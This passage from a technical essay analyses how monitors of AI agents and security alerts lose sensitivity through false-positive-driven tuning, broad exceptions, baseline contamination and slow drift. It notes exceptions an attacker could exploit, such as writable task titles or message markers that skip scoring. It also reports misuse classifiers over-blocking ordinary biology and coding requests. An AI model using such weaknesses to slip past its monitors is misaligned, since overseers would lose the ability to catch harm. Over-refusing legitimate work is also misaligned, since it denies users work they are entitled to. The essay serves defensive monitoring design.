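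Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer networks. If p is the share of events that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on f. Catching all ten harmful sessions instead of nine would raise the company's precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half of its alerts to be true, the company would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alert per 11,000 harmless sessions.

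Axelsson's example was a small office network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even with perfect detection and only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, just 66% of alarms would come from intrusions. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in attacks.

### Too many alerts to read

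If each alert takes five minutes to review, the company's 1,009 daily alerts would take 84 hours. A team that could review only 100 of them, chosen at random, would open about 0.9 true alerts a day, so people would see only 9% of harmful sessions even though the rule detects 90%. A stricter rule that detects only 70%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, would raise 107 alerts a day, and the same team would open about 6.5 true ones. Removing false alarms can therefore help people find more harm even when the rule detects less.

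A long run of false alarms can also make reviewers careless with the alerts they do open, which is known as alert fatigue. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Axelsson also cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

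*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) reports that Yang and colleagues counted 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day at one security operations centre. Only 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from successful attacks. Another 27% came from failed attempts. In 49% of cases, the rule had matched what it was meant to match, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) studied a real company network where six rules from a single security tool raised 15,060 alerts in a week.

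The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue by measurable symptoms, such as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision and the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly label malicious. Under this definition, a site has alert fatigue when such a measure exceeds a limit the site has set. Neither of these measures counts the real attacks that tired reviewers close as false alarms, which are the errors that do the most damage when software learns from reviewers' verdicts.

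### Ranking alerts instead of removing them

A team can cope with too many alerts without changing any rule. In risk-based alerting, software scores each alert by its context, and analysts work down from the highest score until they run out of time. Uetz and colleagues tested five reasons to give an alert a high score: the rule's severity level, many alerts close together, many different rules triggered close together, a rare alert type, and alerts that do not repeat on a schedule.

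The study used eight sets of security alerts from one company network and four test environments. It scored each ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. The best combination averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone and 0.5 for random order. For the company with 1,000 false alerts a day, a score of 0.92 would put an average of 80 false alerts above each true one, compared with 280 for severity alone.

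These results come from network and host monitoring, so they do not show how well the method would rank alerts about AI agents. They also varied between data sets, with an average of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Ranking has one clear advantage over a narrower rule: it keeps low-ranked alerts, so an investigator who later suspects an account can still read them.

### Exceptions

Security teams more often change the rule, and the simplest way is to add an exception.

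Dhananjeyan and Kumaran give two examples from SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules for security logs. One rule raises an alert when somebody deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus program kept triggering it, so a maintainer excluded every account whose name ends in a dollar sign, which is how Windows marks machine accounts. Another rule detects programs that read passwords from the memory of LSASS, a Windows process. A maintainer added one more program to its existing list of exemptions. Both exceptions were reasonable because the alerts were a real nuisance.

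A broad exception can suppress true alerts as well as false ones. Suppose one busy account causes 400 of the company's 1,000 daily false alerts and 3 of the 9 true alerts. Reviewers keep closing its alerts as false, so software exempts the account. A narrower exception could cover only that account's sessions that use the supplier-lookup tool and make fewer than 60 calls.

| | False alerts | True alerts | Precision | Detection rate |
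|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Whole account exempt | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 60% |
| Narrow exception | 620 | 8 | 1.3% | 80% |

With the broad exception, the rule misses four harmful sessions a day instead of one. On a dashboard, the change still looks like an improvement, with 40% fewer alerts and slightly higher precision. Precision rises whenever an exception removes a larger share of the false alerts than of the true ones, and this one removes 40% of the false alerts and 33% of the true ones. The narrow exception removes almost as many false alerts and loses only one true one, but somebody has to work out what the harmless sessions have in common.

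### Why exceptions pile up

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 8,234 changes to SigmaHQ's rules over nine years. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force three years after being added. Most removals happened within six months of the exception being added.

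Exceptions probably persist because people review a rule when it raises too many alerts, and an exception removes those alerts. Adding an exception is also quick, while removing one requires finding out why it was added and whether anybody still needs it.

A rule's importance seems to make no difference to whether its exceptions stay in place. Of the 71 exceptions to rules that were the only ones in the collection covering a particular attack technique, 63 (89%) were still in place, compared with 86% of exceptions where other rules covered the same technique. The difference could easily be due to chance, although 71 is a small group.

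These figures do not show how many attacks the rules miss because of the exceptions, since an exception can be correct and last for years. A more worrying finding is that 64.1% of the file paths listed in the exceptions were ones that a program without special privileges could match by choosing its filename. For instance, an exception for any path that ends in a certain Windows system folder and filename also covers a copy of that folder inside a user's own directory. The paper recommends starting a review with the 12.3% that are both easy to match and broad.

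The same test is useful for AI agents. If an exception applies to sessions whose task title contains "month-end", anyone who can write the title can use it. An exception tied to an account verified by the company's login system is harder to exploit, though someone who has hijacked the agent may already have access to that account.

SigmaHQ's rules are static because people wrote these exceptions by hand, and the evidence concerns security logs. Software that automatically turns verdicts into exceptions would make adding them even easier. There is no reason to expect fewer exceptions to accumulate unless the software also tests old ones and removes them.

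### Thresholds that follow verdicts

Software can also use verdicts to adjust a threshold. In a simple version, it raises the threshold by a small step after each false positive and lowers it by the same step after each true positive. The threshold settles where false and true positives are equally common, which means a precision of 50%. If the upward step is a and the downward step is b, the precision settles at a/(a + b).

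This makes the rule's sensitivity depend on how common attacks are. Suppose the invoice agent has 10 hijacked sessions a day that average 35 calls, with the same standard deviation as its harmless ones. With equal steps, the limit settles at about 32.8 calls, and the rule detects 71% of the hijacked sessions. If there is only one hijacking a day, the limit settles at about 35.7 and the rule detects 43%, even though hijackings are no harder to distinguish from normal work than before.

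When there are no hijackings, every alert is false and every verdict raises the limit. With a step of 0.1 calls, a month without attacks would raise the limit from 32.8 to about 36. When the attacker returned, the rule would detect only 40% of that day's hijacked sessions.

An engineer can avoid this by setting a maximum for the limit, or by basing it on the harm a missed attack would do instead of on the balance of verdicts. Making the downward step larger helps while attacks continue, but not in a month with no true positives to trigger the step.

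### Nautilus Compass

Some monitors learn from the content of false alarms as well as their number. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes one such monitor for coding agents. It checks each user prompt for signs that the agent may be about to forget its instructions or repeat a mistake, but it does not evaluate what the agent does in response.

The monitor compares the prompt with two sets of example sentences, which Wang calls anchors. Positive anchors describe good practice, such as checking a website after deploying it. Negative anchors describe known mistakes, such as putting a secret key in a file. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so the software can measure how similar two sentences are. It averages the prompt's similarity to the three best-matching anchors in each set and subtracts:

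drift = similarity to positive anchors − similarity to negative anchors

A drift score below −0.032 triggers an alert. So does a similarity of at least 0.538 to any single negative anchor.

The learning loop has four steps:

1. The software records each alert with the prompt and the anchors that matched it.
2. The user marks the alert as a true or false positive.
3. The software multiplies the weight of each negative anchor that matched by 0.7 for every false positive and by 1.1 for every true positive, within limits of 0.05 and 2. It adds false-positive prompts to the positive anchors and true-positive prompts to the negative ones.
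4. A test compares the old and new anchors on 100 prompts. It accepts the new set if the AUROC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if the AUROC falls by more than 0.01, and otherwise labels the change "marginal".

With these two multipliers, it takes almost four true positives to undo one false positive, so an anchor keeps its weight only if about 79% of its alerts are true. Nine false positives in a row reduce an anchor from full weight to the minimum. If harm is rare, most anchors would drop to the minimum even if they caught every real case. A close match could still trigger an alert, because the 0.538 limit applies to similarity before weighting.

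Turning false positives into positive anchors carries the same risk as a broad exception. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete a folder and rebuild it, the monitor raises an alert, and the user marks the alert as false because the folder held only temporary files. The request then becomes an example of good practice. A later request to delete a folder of original data would closely resemble it, so it would get a higher score and be less likely to raise an alert.

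### Weaknesses of the Compass test

The test in step 4 should prevent bad updates, but it is weak. It uses 50 acceptable and 50 problematic synthetic prompts, which Wang also used to set the alert thresholds. These form 2,500 pairs of one acceptable and one problematic prompt, and AUROC is the share of pairs ranked in the right order. A rise of 0.005 therefore requires only 13 more correctly ranked pairs, so the software can accept a new set because a single prompt moved past 13 of the other type.

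AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If new positive anchors raise every prompt's drift score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but fewer prompts fall below the threshold of −0.032, so the monitor raises fewer alerts. A monitor that learned mainly from false positives could gradually stop raising alerts without the test ever rejecting a change. Measuring the detection rate at the actual threshold would reveal this.

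The published accuracy has a similar weakness. On the 100 prompts, AUROC rose from 0.51 with abstract maxims as anchors to 0.79 when Wang rewrote them as concrete tasks. It later rose from 0.84 to 0.92 when Wang added ten anchors based on prompts that the monitor had got wrong in the same test. Wang acknowledges that the 0.92 is therefore not an estimate of accuracy on new prompts. The abstract gives 0.83 for prompts from real sessions, but in the section on that test Wang describes the method and says the numbers will follow.

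The software asks users first about alerts with scores close to zero, because verdicts on these should be the most informative. Wang estimates that this reduces the labelling work tenfold, but the estimate is theoretical, and no user study has tested it.

A much simpler change apparently did more. Many false alarms came from automatic messages, such as reminders and tool notifications, that the monitor treated as user prompts. Skipping messages with the markers usually found in these automatic messages removed an estimated 80% of false alerts in Wang's own sessions. This fixes the cause of those false alarms, but an attacker might exploit the exception, since a harmful prompt containing one of the markers could escape scoring.

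### Edits written by a language model

A language model can read hundreds of closed alerts, suggest what they have in common and write a new exception or threshold. *Tuning, Coverage & Continuous Improvement*, an undated guide for security teams, describes two stages of this practice. In the first, the model diagnoses false positives and recommends changes for a person to approve. In the second, the model tunes the rules continuously.

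The guide warns of "tuning to silence", in which a rule gets narrower until it raises almost no alerts. This is likely if the only instruction is to reduce false positives, since a rule that never raises an alert produces no false positives. The guide gives no measurements of how often this happens.

Telling the model to keep all known true positives is better, but it may not be enough. With nine true alerts and 1,000 false ones, a model can probably write conditions that keep all nine and exclude nearly everything else. Some of those conditions may depend on incidental details of the nine cases, such as the hour or the supplier's name, that a tenth attack may not share.

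### What verdicts leave out

All of these methods learn only from sessions that raised alerts, because no others receive a verdict. Every known harmful session therefore raised an alert, so the detection rate appears to be 100%, even after the broad exception, when the true rate has fallen to 60%. Software that treats unreviewed sessions as harmless will also learn that the missed attacks are normal.

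Reviewers can misjudge alerts, and their errors distort the results more when real harm is rare. Suppose they correctly confirm eight of the nine true alerts and wrongly confirm just 1% of the 1,000 false ones. They then label 18 alerts as true positives, and 10 of those are harmless, even though the reviewers judged about 99% of all alerts correctly.

Some errors arise because reviewers have too few labels to choose from. In the security centre that Yang and colleagues measured, about half of all alerts were correct matches on legitimate work. If a reviewer can label these only "true" or "false", either label misleads the software, because "true" suggests an attack and "false" suggests that the rule misidentified the activity. A third label, such as "correct but authorised", would let the software exempt the specific authorisation without changing how the rule identifies the activity.

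Delay introduces another bias, because reviewers may dismiss an obvious false alarm in minutes but need two weeks to confirm a theft. If a new attack causes nine true alerts a day, after two weeks the company will have closed about 14,000 alerts as false and will only just be confirming the first true one. Software that updates the rule every day would learn only from false positives during those two weeks. Waiting until most cases from a given day have closed would reduce this bias, but the rule would adapt more slowly.

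### Finding the missed cases

Reading random sessions seldom turns up rare harm, so it is much more productive to check the alerts that exceptions hide. The broad exception hides 403 alerts a day, 3 of them true. If the software still records these alerts, a reviewer who reads 20 of them at random each day has a 14% chance of seeing a true one on any given day, and an 88% chance of seeing at least one within two weeks. This check finds only harm that the exception hides, not harm that the rule never recognised.

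A second detector can find some of the harm that the first one misses. Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for possible misuse right after it responds, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. On Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Comparing the two gives an estimate of how much self-assessment misses, which can't be estimated from its own alerts alone.

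The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it is a detection rate only to the extent that the other classifier is right. If both classifiers miss the same disguised request, the comparison does not count it as a miss. A 1% false positive rate would produce about 1,000 false alerts per 100,000 harmless conversations, which may be tolerable because the system passes conversations on for investigation rather than blocking them.

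Results from two detectors can also be used to roughly estimate the total number of harmful sessions. If one detector finds 9, the other finds 8, and 7 of these are the same sessions, the estimated total is 9 × 8 / 7, or about 10. This estimate is usually too low, because the formula assumes that the detectors' misses are unrelated, while real detectors tend to miss the same difficult cases.

### How AI companies retuned their misuse classifiers

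AI companies faced these trade-offs publicly in 2026. They use classifiers, which are smaller AI models, to check requests for signs of misuse. These classifiers judge what a request is about, without comparing it with a behavioural baseline, and people decide when to retrain them. Even so, they provide the best-documented cases of companies changing a monitor of deployed AI because of false positives.

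When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, it sent traffic that looked like risky cybersecurity work to a weaker model. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI acknowledges that this could affect legitimate developers and asks them to report mistakes. Affected users can regain access by verifying their identity, which in effect exempts the whole account. OpenAI planned to move most checks from accounts to individual requests, so a false positive would affect one answer instead of a developer's access to the model.

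Anthropic deliberately accepted many false positives when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Requests that triggered a classifier went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate can differ widely between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the tester Artificial Analysis had about 8% of its tasks rerouted this way, while another, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

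The first major retuning made the classifier stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. This correction could not have come from verdicts on alerts, because the safeguards had let the requests through. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also warned users that they might see more false positives from its safeguards for AI development as it refined those classifiers.

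At launch, Fable 5's biology classifier blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about health. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote its rules for which content to block, described harmless uses in more detail and asked experts for comments. It then produced new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use requests. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

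This procedure has a big advantage over learning directly from verdicts, because the new training data can include harmful requests that never raised an alert. But Anthropic did not publish a detection rate before or after the change. Suppose the old classifier stopped 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. The new one would stop about 150, and the reduction would be 85% whether those included all 10 harmful requests or none. Anthropic's check makes it very unlikely that the new classifier would miss all 10, but the word "generally" means it could still miss some.

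By September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session as well, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 confirms that its cyber safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. The new safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model. A safety margin is a range of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks in case some are harmful.

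Comparisons between companies or subjects also depend on what counts as a false positive. In the system card, the term means a block on a use that the classifier is not intended to block. Anthropic intends to block professional work in virology and toxicology, so refusing an honest virologist's harmless request does not count. In September, an Anthropic help page listed biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. That could be true even if many biologists found the model unusable for their research.

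## How can a monitor learn to treat harmful behaviour as normal?

A self-tuning rule can start treating harmful behaviour as normal even if no reviewer gives a wrong verdict. When the software updates its baseline from live telemetry, it includes any harmful sessions it has misclassified as normal. This problem, called baseline contamination, can begin while the monitor collects its initial data, if the agent is already misbehaving, or at any time afterwards.

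### An average that follows a slow rise

Suppose a fault makes the invoice agent repeat some of its lookups, and each repeat copies a supplier's bank details into a log that too many employees can read. The fault worsens, adding 0.1 calls to the average session each day. The monitor updates an exponentially weighted average of calls per session once a day and raises an alert for any session more than 12 calls above it.

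Let L be the gap between the newest daily mean and the baseline. Each update closes a share λ of the gap, and the next day's rise, s, opens it again:

L(t+1) = (1−λ)L(t) + s

The gap stops growing when the two effects cancel out, which happens at

L = s/λ

With λ = 0.1 and a rise of 0.1 calls a day, the baseline trails the true mean by one call. The limit is therefore 11 calls (2.75 standard deviations) above the true mean instead of 12, and the rule flags about 30 of the 10,000 daily sessions instead of 13. The count stays at about 30 for as long as the rise continues, even after 200 days, when the mean has doubled to 40 calls. A fixed limit of 32 would by then flag about 98% of sessions.

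Faster learning makes the rise even harder to detect. With λ = 0.3, the baseline lags by a third of a call and the rule flags about 18 sessions a day. A rolling window of w days also lags by s(w+1)/2.

If the mean had jumped from 20 to 40 overnight, the rule with λ = 0.1 would have raised nearly 60,000 alerts in two weeks. The slow rise to 40 produces about 3,000 extra alerts, spread over 200 days.

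The daily averages still contain clear evidence of the rise, because a one-call gap that keeps the same sign for months is very unlikely to be chance. A rule that judges sessions one at a time does not use that evidence.

### Unusual events that widen the limit

Contamination can also loosen a rule by inflating the estimated spread. Suppose a second fault sends 1% of the agent's sessions into a loop of exactly 60 calls. If the software includes these sessions when it recomputes the baseline, the mean rises only from 20 to 20.4, but the standard deviation rises from 4 to 5.6, which raises the limit from 32 to about 37.

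The rule still flags the looping sessions, but they have made it worse at catching hijacked sessions that average 35 calls. It now catches only 28% of these, down from 77%.

If extreme sessions become common enough, the rule stops flagging them. When 10% of sessions make exactly 200 calls, the mean is 38 and the standard deviation is about 54, so a limit three standard deviations above the mean is 200.4, just above those sessions. Such a rule can never flag a group of identical sessions that makes up 10% or more of its data, however extreme they are, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to their distance from the mean.

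Detectors that compare each event with its nearest neighbours have a similar weakness, since an anomaly that happens repeatedly has close neighbours. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors on recordings from sensors, servers and medical devices. The detectors did better when they compared new data with a first batch than when they used the whole recording. The researchers attribute this to similar anomalies masking one another. They also scaled the data using the mean and standard deviation of the first batch only, so that later anomalies could not distort the scale. Anomalies in the first batch still can, and the scale becomes out of date after a legitimate change.

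### A fixed quota of alerts

A percentile threshold does not depend on the standard deviation, but it fixes the number of alerts in advance. If a rule always flags the top 1% of the invoice agent's sessions, it raises 100 alerts a day however the agent behaves. If harmful sessions rise to 2% and stay there, or 200 a day, the rule misses half of them even if every alert is correct. In general, a rule that flags a share q of all events cannot detect more than q/p of the harmful events when they make up a share p of the total.

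Suppose the 200 harmful sessions average 35 calls, with the usual standard deviation of 4. Once all 200 are in the window, the threshold, set at the 99th percentile, rises from 29.3 calls to about 35.0. The rule then catches about half of the harmful sessions, compared with the 92% it would have caught at the old threshold.

A manager who looks only at alerts would think the monitor had improved, because it still raises 100 a day and about 99 of them are now true. The threshold is a better warning sign, as it has risen by almost six calls. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts a rule to approach a chosen alert rate, has the same limitation in the long run.

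### How much damage contamination does

The invoice examples assume convenient distributions. The best recent evidence of measured effects comes from industrial control. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained 11 detectors on supposedly normal recordings from a water-treatment test plant. They then added attack records to the training data, as might happen if someone mislabels an incident or merges the wrong files.

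Adding randomly chosen attack records equal to 1% of the training data cut the F1 scores of four detectors from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.44. F1 combines precision and detection rate, and a perfect detector scores 1. Three of the four detectors compare each record with nearby training records, so they may classify a new attack as normal because the training data already contains a similar one.

Other detectors hardly changed, but they started from a lower level:

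| Detector | F1, clean training | Attacks missed, clean training | Largest loss of F1 in any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor (density of nearby records) | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Nearest neighbours (distance) | 0.85 | 23% | 0.65 |
| Neural network for sequences | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Principal components (overall pattern) | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Histograms (each measurement separately) | 0.77 | 34% | 0.01 |
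| Isolation forest (random splits) | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |

The detector with the fewest misses on clean data was one of the most fragile. The losses might be larger in practice, because the researchers set every alert threshold using clean, labelled examples of attacks, which most teams that monitor AI agents do not have. The results also come from a single plant.

When a monitor's training data is contaminated with anomalies, the monitor is most likely to miss new anomalies of the same kind. In tests on time series with 2–10% contamination, *IMPACT* (2026) found that competing detectors tended to accept new anomalies resembling those already in the training data. If an agent has been leaking bank details since its first day, a monitor trained on its behaviour would therefore be worst at detecting that leak.

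### Do persistent anomalies fade in practice?

Henshaw and Karmakar state in *From Noise to Signal* (2026) that statistical baselines may lose sensitivity when anomalous behaviour persists, because the baseline comes to include it. They studied login activity on a Linux computer in a small virtual network, where a second machine acted as the attacker. They used hundreds of log events to write 75 short scenarios, such as several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address. They rated each scenario's severity from 0 to 5 and counted the 51 rated 2 or higher as anomalous.

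Researchers compared OpenSearch, which learns a statistical baseline, with Wazuh, which applies rules that people wrote in advance, and with language models that read the scenarios as text.

| System | Anomalies found (of 51) | Borderline anomalies found (of 20) | False alarms (of 24 normal scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSearch | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Wazuh | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 11 | 1 |
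| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 16 | 2 |

A third language model, GPT-OSS 20B, found 16, mainly because it gave a usable answer for only 22 of the 75 scenarios.

The experiment counted how many scenarios each system recognised. It never kept one behaviour going to check whether OpenSearch's alerts tailed off, so these numbers don't measure fading. Henshaw and Karmakar take the claim that alerts fade from earlier work on changing data. OpenSearch's 38 misses are weak support for it, since Wazuh missed 35 without a learned baseline. A simpler explanation for OpenSearch's misses is that many scenarios did not change the counts it was tracking.

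The test setup also gave the language models an advantage. They received a written summary of each scenario and a list of seven warning signs, including perfectly timed retries and changing network addresses, while OpenSearch worked from numerical features. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the models without the list.

The lag calculation shows that fading must happen with a simple average under steady change. How quickly it happens in a commercial product is still unknown. A team could measure this by running the same unwanted behaviour for several weeks and comparing an adaptive monitor with a frozen copy.

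### A fixed reference beside the moving baseline

The most direct protection against slow change is to keep a reviewed reference baseline as well as the adaptive one. The software checks each session against the adaptive baseline and separately compares each day's average with the reference. In the slow-rise example, the agent is four calls above the reference after 40 days. The software can report this in a single notice, whereas checking each session against the reference would eventually flag nearly all of them.

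Explaining each large gap and deciding whether to renew the reference takes reviewing time, even when the gap comes from harmless changes that have added up. Renewal can also hide gradual change. If a reviewer approves a new reference every month, each approval covers a rise of only three calls, but the agent's calls can double after seven approvals. Keeping the first reference for comparison prevents this, as long as the agent was behaving well when the team recorded it.

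Disease surveillance uses a weaker form of the same idea by leaving a gap between the baseline and the day being tested. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks* describes two common rules, C1 and C2, that raise an alert when a day's count is more than three standard deviations above a recent average. C1 uses the previous seven days as its baseline. C2 leaves out the two most recent days, so the first cases of an outbreak do not immediately raise the baseline.

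In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, C2, which leaves a two-day gap between its baseline and the day being tested, detected 39% of simulated outbreaks, while C1, which has no gap, detected 34%. The gain is small, and a two-day gap does little to help detect a rise that lasts for months. The gap also makes a monitor slower to accept legitimate changes.

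### Leaving flagged data out

Software can exclude any session that raised an alert from the data it learns from. This keeps the looping sessions of 60 calls out of the baseline, so the limit stays at 32. It doesn't help with the slow rise, because almost none of the sessions in that rise raise an alert.

*MemStream* (Bhatia, Jain and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach on network-intrusion data. Its detector keeps a memory of recent normal records and scores each new record by its distance from the closest ones. If the score is below an update threshold, the new record replaces the oldest in memory.

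They then put one attack record into the memory. With a loose update threshold, more attacks could be added because they resembled the first. The detector's AUROC was 0.771 with the loose threshold and 0.933 with a suitable one. Averaging the distance to the three closest stored records, instead of using only the closest, raised these scores to 0.888 and 0.965 because a single bad record then had less influence.

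A threshold can also be so strict that it removes the benefit of updating. On a second set of network data, the detector scored 0.980 with a suitable threshold but only 0.938 with stricter ones, the same as with no updating. The right setting is hard to guess because it varies with the data. A threshold of 1 worked best on this second set but was too loose on the first, where it did harm.

Leaving out sessions that raise alerts can stop the baseline from adapting at all. Suppose an approved tool makes the invoice agent check every line of an invoice, and its mean jumps from 20 calls to 60. The old limit of 32 is now seven standard deviations below the mean, so almost every session raises an alert and is left out. The baseline stays at 20, and the rule produces 10,000 false alarms a day until a person steps in. If the software had learned from all sessions with λ = 0.1, false alarms would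 have fallen to about 50 a day after a month.

A jump to 40 calls delays the rule's adaptation but doesn't prevent it, because the few sessions that still pass unflagged raise the baseline. After seven daily updates, the rule flags 60% of harmless sessions, compared with 27% if it had learned from all sessions, including those it flagged.

Excluding flagged sessions can also narrow the baseline even when behaviour has not changed. Suppose a rule flags sessions more than two standard deviations from the mean in either direction, which initially include 4.6% of harmless ones. Removing them lowers the next estimate of the standard deviation, so the rule flags and removes more sessions. After many rounds, the estimate settles at about 2.9 calls instead of 4, and the rule flags nearly 15% of harmless sessions. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the effect is negligible.

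*Real-time Fuel Leakage Detection via Online Change Point Detection* (2024) reports a similar problem in simulated fuel leaks. The monitor had a much higher false alarm rate when it kept only samples close to the centre of its data than when it kept a random selection.

A compromise is to cap a flagged session's count at the limit when updating the baseline. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes a related method for animal disease, in which software corrects suspicious counts by an amount based on each algorithm's detection limit. For the invoice agent, capping would let the baseline rise by at most 1.2 calls a day, a tenth of the 12-call margin. Half of the sessions would pass a little over three weeks after the jump to 60 calls. A harmful jump of the same size would pass just as soon, so capping mainly gives people time to investigate.

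### Medians instead of means

Robust statistics limit the influence of extreme values, whether or not those values are harmful. The median can replace the mean, and the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.48, can replace the standard deviation. When 10% of the agent's sessions make 200 calls, a limit based on these two numbers is about 34, compared with 200.4 for one based on the mean and standard deviation.

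But robust statistics can also give too little weight to a legitimate minority. Suppose 20% of invoices are long and need about 45 calls. The ordinary limit of 57 would flag almost none of them, while the robust limit of about 38 would flag more than 1,900 harmless sessions a day. Separate baselines for long and short invoices would solve this, if the telemetry records which type each session handles.

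The median also needs about 57% more data than the mean to reach the same precision on normally distributed measurements, which matters for new agents. It does not protect against the slow rise either, because the median rises when every session gets longer.

In the water-treatment tests, one of the 11 detectors was a robust version of the Mahalanobis distance, which ignores the most extreme training records. Its F1 score fell by at most 0.13, but its score on clean data, 0.73, was the lowest of the 11. Several detectors without this protection, including the isolation forest and the histograms, had smaller drops.

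### Limits on total movement

Limiting how far the baseline can move from its reviewed value makes slow change easier to detect. Suppose the baseline can rise by four calls, from 20 to 24, before a person must approve any further increase. In the slow-rise example, the baseline reaches 24 after about 50 days and stays there, which holds the alert limit at 36. The agent's calls keep rising, so the rule flags about 228 sessions a day by day 80 and 1,587 by day 120, compared with a steady 30 a day when the baseline could move freely.

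Limiting only the speed of change would not achieve this. For example, a limit of half a call a day would never affect a rise of 0.1 calls a day.

Legitimate change would again cause false alerts. After the harmless jump to 28 calls, the rule would keep raising 228 of them a day until somebody approved a new baseline. The rule would also miss harmful behaviour within the permitted range, and a limit of 36 lets more hijacked sessions through than a limit of 32.

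People can also deliberately mislead detectors that learn from unvetted data. Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that, for one simple detector, suitable limits on learning reduce the effect of such attacks.

A cruder way to slow a baseline's shift is to average the agent's entire history, so that each new day counts for less. Kloft and Laskov point out that such a baseline adjusts poorly to legitimate changes. After 200 days at 20 calls and 30 days at 28, the average is only 21, and the rule would flag about 1,000 harmless sessions a day.

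### Cleaning the training data

When a detector learns from stored data, software can try to remove harmful records first. A crude method is to delete the records with the most extreme scores. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) warns that this can over-correct. Harmful records left in the data make the detector raise too few alerts, but deleting too many high-scoring records also removes normal ones, and the detector then raises too many alerts.

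If the invoice data were clean and the software deleted the top 1% anyway, the 99.865th percentile of the remaining sessions would be about 29 calls instead of 32. The rule would then flag about 113 harmless sessions a day instead of 13. The paper proposes having people check a limited number of suspicious records before removing them, which is more reliable but takes their time.

*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither labels nor an estimate of how much of the data is contaminated. It trains a small neural network to reproduce each record and measures the quality of the copy over the first ten rounds of training. This quality tends to fluctuate differently for anomalies than for normal records, so the software removes records with unusual fluctuations. Across ten data sets, mainly network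 traffic and images but also card payments and heart recordings, training detectors on the cleaned data improved their F1 by 11.2% on average.

The method discards up to 10% of the normal data and removes supposed anomalies even when there are none. It also works poorly on heavily contaminated data, where harmful records are no longer rare. The researchers assume that unusual training records are harmful noise, which would be risky for the invoice agent. The agent's three busy month-end days make up 10% of the month, so a cleaning program could delete most of them and leave a baseline against which every month-end looks anomalous.

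Cleaner data does not always give better detection. Chae, Wang and Qin (2026), in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, studied image-inspection systems that store examples of normal items. Their filter removed nearly all contamination and improved detection in all 12 comparisons. But when they varied how much data the filter kept, the least contaminated set of examples did not give the best detection. Detection kept improving as they kept more examples, even though some of the added ones were contaminated. A team that cleans its training data should therefore test the resulting detector on known harmful cases rather than rely on a low contamination figure.

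## Does automatic tuning improve detection?

In tests on cloud, network and log data, updating a detector after a baseline shift usually worked better than leaving it unchanged. Most of the measured benefit was fewer false alarms. In most of these tests the updates depended on correct labels for the new data, and some updates made detection worse. There is much less evidence for AI agents, and most of it comes from simulations.

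### What a fair test needs

A test of tuning should keep its data in time order. Suppose the invoice agent gets its supplier-lookup tool in March, and its sessions grow from 20 calls to 28. If a researcher shuffles a year of sessions and trains a detector on a random 90% of them, the training data will include sessions from after the change, so the test won't measure how well the detector would have handled the new behaviour when it first appeared.

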